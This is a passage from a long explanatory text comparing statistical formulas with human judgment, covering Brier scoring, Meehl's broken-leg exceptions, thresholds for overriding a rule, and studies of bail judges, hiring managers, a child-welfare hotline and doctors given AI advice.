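These successes are puzzling because experts presumably use mental shortcuts too. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of notes on the dispute, offers several possible explanations without choosing among them. The tests of experts may have been unnatural, the shortcuts may fail in clinical work, or clinical judgment may be about as accurate as a brain can manage in the time available. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that clinicians lack the feedback needed to put facts in order, and that having to justify their decisions pushes them to consider everything. Whatever the explanation, the antibiotic rule's success does little to support intuition. Doctors made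 it a fixed, written rule and tested it on real cases, so it has the consistency and checking that unaided judgment lacks.

### Recht's derivation

According to Recht, formulas also win because of the way researchers score forecasts. He first groups people whose recorded data are identical. A forecaster who uses only those data has no basis for treating two members of a group differently, so everyone in the group gets the same forecast, *p*, between 0 and 1. Each person's outcome is either 1 (success) or 0 (failure).

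The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a lower score is better. If a share *q* of the group succeeds, the forecaster is off by 1 − *p* for those people and by *p* for the rest. The group's average score is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on how mixed the group is. The second term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. So the best forecast for the group is its success rate. This is true of every group, so the best forecasts from the recorded data are a table of each group's success rate.

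If 70% of a group succeeds, always forecasting 0.7 gives a mean squared error of 0.21. A judge who switches at random between 0.5 and 0.9 also forecasts 0.7 on average, but each forecast misses the true rate by 0.2. This adds 0.2², or 0.04, and raises the error to 0.25.

Now suppose another judge has *private information*, meaning relevant facts missing from the recorded data. She can tell that 40% of the group will all succeed and that the other 60% will succeed half the time. She forecasts 1 for the first set, scoring 0, and 0.5 for the others, scoring 0.25. Her average is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, well below the table's 0.21. Noise could still undo most of this advantage. If she wavered between 0.2 and 0.8 for the uncertain people instead of saying 0.5, her average would rise to 0.204.

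The result also depends on the score. If researchers used hit rates instead, predicting success for everybody would be right 70% of the time. The judge with private information would be right about the 40% and about half of the 60%, which also comes to 70%. Her knowledge would not improve her score, although it could matter a great deal in a decision. Someone who will take a risk only if success is at least 75% likely should decline based on the group's 70% success rate, but accept on learning that they are among the fortunate 40%. Recht calls this dependence of the best forecast on the chosen score "metrical determinism."

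Nobody knows a group's true success rate, so forecasters estimate it from earlier cases. With *n* earlier cases, the estimate's error adds *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* to the score on average. With only five, that is 0.042 in the example, slightly more than the wavering judge's noise adds. Similar cases quickly become scarce as forecasters use more facts. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow about two million combinations, and he had 3,000 men, so most combinations would have contained nobody. Adding up points let him pool men with different records, at the risk of pooling men who were not really alike.

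### What the argument assumes

Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate than intuition "almost by definition." This is true of forecasts that use only the recorded data, provided the formula's estimated rates are close to the real ones. The derivation doesn't establish whether a person who knows more than the recorded data will do better. The clinicians in Grove's meta-analysis usually did know more, but they seldom beat the formulas, either because the extra knowledge added little or because they lost more accuracy through inconsistency and poor weighting than they gained from it. This result is empirical, so it may not hold for the nurse.

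The argument also depends on there being a short list of possible outcomes. "Will she regret the move within two years?" has a yes-or-no answer that someone could check. Meehl thought human expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, such as "What would her life be like there?" Reducing a decision to a question that can be scored may leave out what the person cares about.

Every fact the formula uses must also be in the record. The nurse's assistant, for example, had only what she had typed. Computers can now process far more than in 1954, including a doctor's written notes, but somebody still has to write those notes.

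Finally, the result assumes that the future resembles the past. Illinois parole tables overpredicted violations after violation rates fell, and Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. Dawes and colleagues reply that people can update formulas more systematically than intuitions. They cite an analysis of 82 law schools over three years, in which the statistician Donald Rubin adjusted each school's formula partway toward the average formula for all the schools. The adjusted formulas generally predicted new students' grades better than either the school's own formula from the year before or the average formula. But hardly any family changes cities often enough to provide new outcomes every year, as law school grades do.

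### Can an average guide one person?

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 to applying group rates to individuals. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. In his view, that person is certain to reoffend or certain not to, depending on the causes in his own life, and psychological causation is "always personal and never actuarial."

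Allport may be right about the causes, but a forecaster who doesn't know them still has to make a forecast. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasting 0.8 for everyone in the group scores 0.16. A forecaster who follows Allport's standard and predicts only with certainty scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, so the average score is the share of mistakes. To beat the group rate, this forecaster would have to be right more than 84% of the time, and predicting that everybody will reoffend is right only 80% of the time. The 80% figure thus describes what the forecaster knows about the person, and using it is better than pretending to know more.

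Recht quotes a different reply from 1952 by Austin Bradford Hill, an early champion of randomized trials in medicine. Hill said that if every patient were truly unique, doctors would have no basis for treatment either, because they too choose what has worked for other patients. A clinician who relies on experience is also counting cases, usually fewer of them and less carefully.

Hill (1966), in *Reflections on the Controlled Trial*, conceded more to the critics, accepting that a trial can show which drug is better on average but not what will happen to a particular patient. He still thought the average useful. For example, after one trial found little difference between cortisone and aspirin for early rheumatoid arthritis, a doctor could start with whichever was likely to have fewer side effects and switch if it failed. Hill also wanted trials to record more about each patient, so that doctors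 could learn who responds to which treatment. He discussed a proposal to give one patient each treatment several times, which would show directly what suits that person. This works only for chronic conditions in which the patient returns to the same state after each treatment, and few large life decisions can be repeated from the same starting point.

Meehl accepted that cases differ, but asked how anyone would know that a forecaster can spot the differences. When a clinician says that a patient is unlike those in the actuarial table, the only way to test that judgment is to count how often such judgments have been right. In his words, "always the actuary will have the final word." That test is reasonable for a psychiatrist with hundreds of patients, but someone deciding whether to leave a marriage usually has no comparable set of past judgments to count.

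A harder problem is choosing which group to use. The nurse belongs to the group of nurses who change cities, the group of parents who move with a teenager, and the group of people who return to a city where they once studied. These groups may have different rates of regret, and each rate may be correct for its group. *Authors' reply*, a rejoinder in a dispute over tests that predict violence, quotes Grove and Meehl themselves calling this "a real problem, not a fallacious objection." A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer people, so its rate is less reliable. No general rule determines how narrow the group should be, and an AI system that reports one percentage without naming the group has chosen the group for the user.

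Even with the right group, the nurse might ask why she should care about an average when she will make this decision only once. One reply is that a life contains many decisions, about jobs, homes, treatments and money, and a better way of predicting will give better results across them. Dawes and colleagues recommend treating each prediction as one of a set of similar ones. The benefit is real but uncertain. Suppose one source of predictions is right 66% of the time and another 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. After ten decisions, the better source would be ahead about 52% of the time, tied about 18% and behind about 30%. Many people who relied on the better source all their lives would never see evidence that it was better.

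A stronger reply applies even to a choice made only once. Meehl later imagined a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. One has live rounds in one of its six chambers, and the other has them in five. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, but he still has good reason to take the first gun. Researchers need many cases to find out which option has better odds, but a person who already knows the odds can use them in a single case.

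The prisoner's choice is easy because the possible outcomes are the same with either gun and only the odds differ. The nurse's options also differ in how bad a mistake would be. If a failed move would use up her savings or make her daughter lose a year of school, later good decisions may not make up for it. That is a reason for her to accept less risk, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

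## When an exceptional fact justifies an override

The nurse would have a reason to doubt the forecast itself if she knew something about her case that the formula left out. Meehl accepted from the start that such facts exist. In his best-known example, as Grove and Meehl retell it, a sociologist's formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with the 84%. A *broken-leg fact* is a rare, easily checked fact that the formula leaves out and that plainly reverses its prediction.

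The equation leaves out facts like a broken leg because they are too rare for a researcher to bother with. Grove and Meehl argue that such facts still matter. A wrong forecast matters to the person it concerns, and there are many kinds of rare fact. If 50 unrelated kinds each turned up in one case in 500, almost one case in ten would contain at least one of them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out in 1989 that a formula could in theory allow for such events, but that the range of possible events is endless.

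### The professor and patient Jones

In his 1957 article, Meehl named four features that make it safe to override the equation in the professor's case. The broken leg is an objective fact, which anyone can confirm by looking at the cast. Its effect is close to certain, since a man in a hip cast does not go to the movies. The effect also holds regardless of other factors, such as whether the professor loves westerns or has a free ticket. Finally, the reasoning relies on common knowledge about broken legs rather than on a doubtful theory.

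Meehl contrasted the professor with a patient called Jones. The staff also doubt the formula's forecast for Jones, but they base their doubts on psychological theory, which often refers to things nobody can see, such as a hidden motive. Two clinicians may disagree about whether a patient has the motive and what it would make him do, and other things in his life may cancel its effect. Such an objection can lack all four features and still feel as obvious to the staff as a cast on a leg.

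Clinicians have believed some bad theories for a long time. *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (Bishop and Trout, 2005) gives the example of autism, which experts once blamed on rejection by the child's mother. The evidence was that parents of autistic children could readily recall times when they had not accepted the child, but most parents presumably could too.

Meehl concluded that people should override a formula when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom."

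### Three possible exceptions

In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl described three ways a person might still improve on a rule. The person might have a well-tested theory, know of rare events or goals that the rule leaves out, or notice complex interactions between factors.

Bishop and Trout call a rule "grounded" if people understand why it works. One rule for judging how far a prostate cancer has spread uses the patient's age, a blood test, a pathologist's grading of tissue samples and a scan. Doctors understand well why each of these except age predicts the spread, so they can sometimes tell when the rule will fail. Nobody has a confirmed theory of why Dawes's formula for predicting couples' happiness works, so nobody can say with much confidence which couples it doesn't fit. The nurse has no theory comparable to the doctors' of who regrets moving to another city. Even with a grounded rule,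 an expert's advantage may not last, because researchers can add the expert's knowledge to a new version.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives a supply shortage and a planned promotion as examples of rare events that a sales model may not know about. In the laboratory studies it reviews, people used such information but gave it the wrong weight, and they did not improve with time. Business students did better with rumors about where a series of numbers was heading, making good use of the true ones and quickly spotting the false ones. That is encouraging for someone with inside knowledge, although the students could presumably check each rumor against the next few numbers, and the nurse can't do that with gossip about a hospital.

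A rule can also leave out a goal, such as living near family, and a person who overrides it for that reason isn't disputing the forecast.

An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another. The nurse might cope with night shifts while her mother is nearby to look after her daughter, or with living far from her mother if she works days, but not with both night shifts and the distance. Grove and Meehl found that formulas with interactions did better than simpler ones in comparisons with clinicians, but by only about two percentage points in hit rate once they excluded Goldberg's study. If interactions add so little when a formula handles them consistently, a vague sense that "it all adds up differently in my case" is unlikely to add much.

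### How often an override has to be right

Many facts have only some of a broken leg's four features. Whether such a fact justifies an override depends on how often the rule is right and how much more common the fact is when the rule is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose a rule chooses between two options and is right in 75 of 100 cases. A person follows it in 80 cases and overrides it in 20. If the person picks those 20 no better than at random, the rule will have been right in about 15 of them and wrong in five. Because there are only two options, the overrides make those 15 answers wrong and the other five right, so accuracy falls from 75% to about 65%.

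To break even, the person has to choose 20 cases to override in which the rule is wrong about ten. If it is wrong about 12 of them, accuracy rises to 79 percent. Overriding therefore helps only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, even though it is wrong in only a quarter of all cases.

Something prompts each override, whether a fact or a feeling, and the same sign will sometimes appear when the rule is right. Let *a* be the rule's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors in which the sign appears, and *k* the share of its correct answers in which the sign appears. Overriding whenever the sign appears corrects a share (1 − *a*) × *h* of all cases and spoils a share *a* × *k*. It improves accuracy only if

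*h* / *k* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

For a rule that is right 75% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.75/0.25, or 3, so the sign must be more than three times as common when the rule is wrong as when it is right. The threshold is 9 for a rule that is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one that is right 60% of the time.

A sign that a rule is wrong can be real evidence and still not justify an override. Suppose the sign appears in eight of the rule's 25 errors (32%) and in 12 of its 75 correct answers (16%). It is twice as common when the rule is wrong, and its presence raises the chance of an error from 25% to 40%. But the rule is still more likely to be right, so overriding it whenever the sign appears would correct eight answers and spoil 12, lowering accuracy from 75% to 71%.

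Matthews (2025) uses the same kind of counting to explain cancer screening. If 1,000 women take a test and five have cancer, the test detects about four of the five and gives about 100 false alarms. Only about 4% of the positive results are correct, even though a positive result is 8.5 times as common among women who have cancer as among women who don't. A very accurate rule's errors are also rare, so most apparent signs of an error will be false alarms.

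### When one mistake is worse than the other

The thresholds in the table show how many times as common the sign must be when the rule is wrong as when it is right. They assume that overriding the rule by mistake does as much harm as following it by mistake. Otherwise, the threshold must be multiplied by the harm of the first mistake and divided by the harm of the second.

| Rule's accuracy | Both mistakes equally bad | Mistaken override three times as bad | Wrongly following three times as bad |
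|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 3 |

Suppose a rule classifies a patient's chest pain as harmless. Wrongly overriding it would mean an unnecessary night under observation, while wrongly following it could kill the patient, so a doctor should override it on even a slight suspicion that it is wrong. If the recommendation were to stop a treatment that is keeping a patient alive, wrongly following it would again be the worse error. But if the rule advised against a risky operation, wrongly overriding it might be worse, and the doctor would need much stronger evidence.

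At a threshold of 1, a slight sign that the rule is wrong is enough to justify an override. Below 1, the person should do the opposite of what the rule recommends unless there is some sign that the rule is right. The threshold falls below 1 when a recommendation ignores the potential losses, and the remedy is to account for those losses correctly rather than to look for exceptional facts.

We can calculate the threshold more exactly when a rule gives a separate probability for each case. The professor's 84% chance of going to the movies gives a threshold of 0.84/0.16, or 5.25, which a broken leg easily exceeds. A forecast of 55% gives a threshold of only about 1.2. Meehl's "very, very seldom" is therefore good advice for confident forecasts but too strict for close ones, where a fairly ordinary fact can justify an override.

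With more than two options, overriding becomes harder to justify, because a person who correctly rejects the rule's choice may still pick another wrong one. If that happens half the time, the rule would have to be wrong in at least 14 of 20 overrides for the person to gain.

### What the experts' record implies

Grove and Meehl used similar arithmetic to work out how often experts had been right when they disagreed with formulas. An expert and a formula are equally accurate when they make the same prediction, so experts who were usually right in their disagreements would have beaten the formulas overall. They seldom did, so Grove and Meehl conclude that experts who thought they had spotted a broken leg were usually mistaken. The many studies in which experts and formulas were about equally accurate support a milder conclusion, since the experts in those studies must have been right in about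 half of their disagreements.

Experts may not have noticed this because they remember the cases in which they could have corrected the formula and forget those in which they would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Any policy of overriding produces both kinds of case unless the person is infallible.

Grove and Meehl also saw a gap in their own argument. Experts often disagree with a formula without having noticed anything exceptional, because they weigh the same facts differently or inconsistently. Suppose an expert departs from a formula in 30 of 100 cases. In five of them she has noticed something exceptional, and she is right in four. In the other 25 she has weighed the facts badly, and she is right in ten. Compared with the formula, she gains three correct answers in the exceptional cases and loses five in the rest, so she gets two fewer right overall. If someone persuaded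 her to ignore exceptional facts but she still departed from the formula in the other 25 cases, she would get five fewer right.

The better advice for her is to follow the formula by default and override it only for a clear exception. Grove and Meehl recommend this if research bears it out, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that, for algorithms in general, people may have information that no algorithm received, so it is often more useful to ask whether their judgment can improve the best available algorithm than whether they beat it on average. The expert in the example does worse than the formula overall but could still improve it.

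She would have to know which of her disagreements to act on, and people seem to be poor at this. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable. Telling people to override less often would correct only the second error.

### When a feeling counts as evidence

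Many overrides start with a feeling that something is wrong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when such feelings deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

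Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Researchers found that some of them could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. By asking the nurses about particular cases, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program. A feeling may therefore be useful even when the person can't give a reason for it.

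Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training, watched them in field tests, and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Even after reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, he still felt certain about each new candidate.

A person can be skilled at one task and have no skill at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal for professionals, including nurses. The nurse with the job offer may be very good at seeing that a cardiac patient is getting worse, and she has had thirteen years of daily practice at reading her daughter's moods. But she has had little practice at predicting how she or her daughter will feel two years after moving to a new city, and feedback on such predictions is slow. Kahneman and Klein list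 job turnover, which is closely related to her question, among the tasks where formulas do much better than human judges.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Like the waiter who expects a poor tip, someone who distrusts every new manager and treats them coldly may collect years of what looks like evidence that the distrust was justified.

The strength of a feeling is a poor guide to whether it meets the two conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is sparse and unreliable. Bishop and Trout cite an experiment in which people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time.

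### Bishop and Trout on departing from a rule

Bishop and Trout advise people to resist overriding a well-tested rule "well beyond what intuitively seems reasonable," because people are so easily convinced that they have found an exception. They call the usual practice of following a rule except when it seems wrong "selective defection," and report that people in laboratory studies found more exceptions, or "broken legs," than there were. Their example of a good exception is extreme. A psychologist who had developed a rule to predict which people convicted of child sexual abuse would offend again was asked about broken legs. The psychologist admitted that one should always correct the rule if it gave a dead person some chance of reoffending.

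Bishop and Trout also consider what to do when someone applies a rule to a new kind of case. Researchers developed a guide for estimating the risk of violence using psychiatric patients in Canada, and later found that it also worked for other groups. Suppose someone wants to use it in India, where, as far as they know, nobody has tested it. The guide may well be less accurate there, but so may a person's judgment. The choice should depend on which is likely to be better in the new setting. This is a strong argument for using a rule that has already succeeded with several different groups, but a much weaker one for using a rule with one success or none.

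Bishop and Trout also advise people to test the rule against expert predictions before relying on it when the stakes are high, the setting is new, and there is time. They recommend keeping the rule up to date, which will often do more good than working out when to override it. After a justified override, they recommend going back to the rule for the next case, because each exception weakens the habit of using it.

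Klein designed the "premortem" for teams, whose members imagine that their plan has failed and spend two minutes writing down why. Someone about to override a recommendation could do the same alone to check that decision.

### Three facts in the nurse's case

Suppose the nurse tells the assistant that she would mind a failed move and a missed one equally. With the same 35% chance of regret, the advice is now to accept the job, so overriding it means declining. Suppose also that the chatbot's 35% is as reliable as a tested formula's forecast, which is a large assumption. To justify declining, a fact must then be more than about 1.9 times (65/35) as common among nurses who come to regret such a move as among those who don't.

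A few days before the deadline, the nurse's mother learns that she has a progressive disease and will need daily help within months. The diagnosis is objective, and nobody needs a doubtful theory to see that daily care is impossible from three hours away. The nurse still has to check whether other factors could cancel its effect on the decision. If a brother lives nearby and can take over, or if her mother is willing to move to the city, the diagnosis may not change the decision. If neither is possible, the diagnosis is about as close to a broken leg case as a personal decision is likely to come. A diagnosis of mildly raised blood pressure would be just as objective but would have almost no effect on the decision.

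Meehl's sociologist could not put a broken leg into his equation, but the nurse can tell the assistant about her mother's daily care and ask again. If it still recommends accepting, she can check whether its reasons take that care into account.

The nurse also has a bad feeling about the new ward's manager, whom she met on a 40-minute video call. Informal interviews tend to make experts' forecasts worse, and she was likewise judging a stranger from one short conversation. She has worked for only a handful of managers, and she never found out what the ones she turned down were like.

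Nobody knows how well the feeling predicts regret, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose half of the nurses who go on to regret a move would have the bad feeling, and 30% of those who don't. Out of 200 nurses with a 35% chance of regret, 70 would regret moving, and 35 of them would have had the feeling. So would 39 of the other 130. Of the 74 nurses with the feeling, 47% would regret the move. The feeling would therefore raise her risk from 35% to 47%, which is a substantial change but not quite enough to justify declining.

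She can do better by looking for the cause of the feeling, as the researchers did with the nurses who cared for newborns. She may remember from the call that the manager twice avoided a question about night shifts. She could then ask her former colleague at the hospital how the shifts are shared out and how many nurses left the ward last year. If half of them resigned, she has a fact she can check, which is much better evidence than her unease.

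Her remaining reason is that she believes she is unlike other people and that figures about other nurses therefore don't apply to her. As with Hill's patients, being unique in some ways doesn't make other people's results irrelevant. Her belief also doesn't indicate whether she is more or less likely than others to regret moving. People who later regret a move have probably thought themselves exceptional about as often as people who don't, which would put the ratio near 1.

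A specific difference could be much stronger evidence. If she has twice moved to a new city and come home within a year, that is a matter of record and closely resembles the outcome she is trying to predict. Such a history could easily be more than twice as common among people who regret moving as among those who don't, which would be enough to justify turning the job down.

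## What happened when people were free to override

The nurse has already read the assistant's advice. In most of the older comparisons, the expert and the formula worked separately, but a smaller body of research covers people who, like her, can see the answer and reject it. In one of these studies, Rorer and Goldberg showed a rule's answers to people judging questionnaire profiles. The judges knew how accurate the rule was and could use it or ignore it, and they improved only modestly. According to Dawes, Faust and Meehl, every one of them would have done better by always following the rule.

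Leli and Filskov found much the same with brain impairment. Seeing the rule's answers raised inexperienced clinicians' accuracy from 63% to 68% and experienced clinicians' from 58% to 75%, still below the rule's 83%. In every 100 cases, experienced clinicians' overrides made eight more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. For inexperienced clinicians, the difference was 15.

### Bail decisions in one city

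Those exercises did not affect anyone's liberty or health. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025) examines overrides that did have consequences, made by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The judges decided whether each arrested person should go free until trial. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again. For each defendant they received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained details that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any signs of mental illness. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which tended to last less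 than five minutes. The researchers could therefore read most of what the judges had read.

In 37,855 cases, the judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

Some overrides reflect a judge's goals. A judge who thinks that jail before trial does great harm will release more people than the algorithm recommends, even if she agrees with all its risk scores. To account for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 84.5% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 84.5% with the lowest risk scores. Since the number released is the same in both cases, any difference in misconduct comes from which defendants the judge chose to release.

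As with Kleinberg's calculation, nobody can observe what the jailed defendants with low scores would have done if released. The researchers estimated this by comparing judges, who saw similar mixes of defendants because cases went to whichever judge was on shift. Some judges released almost everyone whose score fell below a given cutoff, so misconduct among the people they released is close to the true rate for that whole group. For each cutoff, the researchers plotted every judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, fitted a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the 84.5% of defendants with the lowest scores and 14.7% for all defendants.

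At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random, but this estimate is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with anything from about 42% to 97%.

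The algorithm was fairly easy to beat. Releasing the 84.5% of defendants with the lowest scores, instead of a random 84.5%, would have lowered the misconduct rate by less than one percentage point. Most judges still did not beat it. Among the people they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, which is more than the estimate for releasing everybody. As a group, the judges therefore seem to have jailed people who were less risky than the ones they released.

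Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges were pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse. When they divided the cases by the defendant's race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. These checks can't rule out every private aim a judge might have, but they make it hard to explain the result by the judges' goals alone.

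### What the better judges did differently

The judges averaged about 600 cases each, still too few to identify reliably which ones had beaten the algorithm. The researchers therefore separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. The first group's choices raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the other judges' choices lowered it by 1.5 points. Luck doesn't seem to explain the difference, because judges' results in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their results in the second half.

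Years of experience, a law degree, political affiliation and time as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Both groups rejected the algorithm's advice about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded histories.

The two groups of judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Much as Goldberg had done with his psychologists, the researchers built a model that imitated each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm also used. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than the model of themselves, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The other judges also used extra information, or tried to, but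 it made them less accurate than their model.

The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people whose reports showed no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these details did little to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race. The survey is only suggestive, because it was small and recorded what judges believed they did, but it agrees with the court records.

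The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant before them. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime after being released to await trial, usually by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the drop was ten points for non-white defendants and less than one for white defendants. Misconduct among those released didn't measurably decrease, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

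### Hiring managers and their exceptions

Employers face a similar choice about how much freedom to give their managers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses records from 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-center work. The median worker stayed only 99 days. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on answers that had predicted success among earlier workers. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. After a site adopted the test, new workers stayed just over 25% longer.

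The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. Exceptions were common, averaging 22% of the possible maximum. The managers who made the most exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for the ratings of the people who had applied. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, these managers should have hired the best workers. Output per hour, recorded for about a quarter of the workers, was no higher, so there was no sign that these managers had given up longer stays to get faster workers.

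This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bail. The records contain hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would appear to have passed them over. People might be more likely both to turn down job offers and to resign at a site they dislike, which is why the researchers compared managers at the same site. The finding also concerns managers rather than single decisions. It implies that many exceptions were mistakes, but some may still have been shrewd.

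Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from medicine. Jason Abaluck and others found that when doctors departed from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, differences in how patients respond to treatment usually did not justify the departure.

### Catching a wrong score

People did much better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zero when a family did have a history, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

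De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Workers also resisted some false alarms, investigating 57% of the calls that the tool had flagged as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the calls it had flagged as mandatory. Below the highest scores, however, they showed little ability to spot a score that was too high.

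After the tool arrived, the workers investigated more of the high-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones than before, so they weren't just ignoring it. But they could still open the original records, and they had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, although they can't separate the causes because the fault wasn't a planned experiment. The workers may have seen a long history in a family's file and acted on it without ever suspecting that the score was wrong.

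These errors were unusually easy to catch. The missing facts were objective and obviously relevant to risk, much like a broken leg, and a worker could find them in minutes. The bail judges were mostly trying to tell when a correctly calculated score would turn out wrong, which is harder, and the hotline results don't show that anyone could do that.

### Following wrong advice

Doctors in two recent experiments had enough evidence to reject an AI system's advice, but most of them followed it anyway. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second,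 70% recovered either way. The doctors learned immediately whether each patient had recovered, and at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works (105 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works (105 doctors) | Barely sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
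| Drug is useless (118 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless (118 doctors) | Barely sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor left about 13 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, and six or seven fewer patients recovered as a result. In the second, the doctors mistakenly trusted both the labels and the drug. Doctors who thought the AI system was reliable were no more likely to be misled than those who didn't.

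Following the labels also limited the evidence doctors saw. A doctor who seldom treats "barely sensitive" patients will see few of them recover after treatment, and may conclude that the label was right. Vinas and colleagues found that doctors who gave those patients more doses rated the drug higher for them, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The setting was artificial. A real doctor would know the patient's history and something about the drug, and might have heard whether anyone had tested the AI system. These doctors had only a label and a result, so it was reasonable to trust the label at first. But it is worrying that they changed their minds so little after 60 results.

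Advice can also change decisions even when it contains no claim that could be right or wrong, as Kentucky's 2011 recommendations to bail judges did. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*, scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, so judges were now advised to be lenient with a defendant who scored 13 but not with one who scored 14.

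The rise of about 50% in lenient decisions overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk scores, which some had been ignoring. In a 2025 version of her paper, Albright estimates that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff. She also found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors, even though any judge could see without the score that they were low risk.

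Mistaken recommendations have the same effect. Albright describes a study of sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, who used cases in which somebody had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The errors changed the sentences judges gave. But according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too short for violent offenses and to discount those that were too long.

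### When people and AI systems work together

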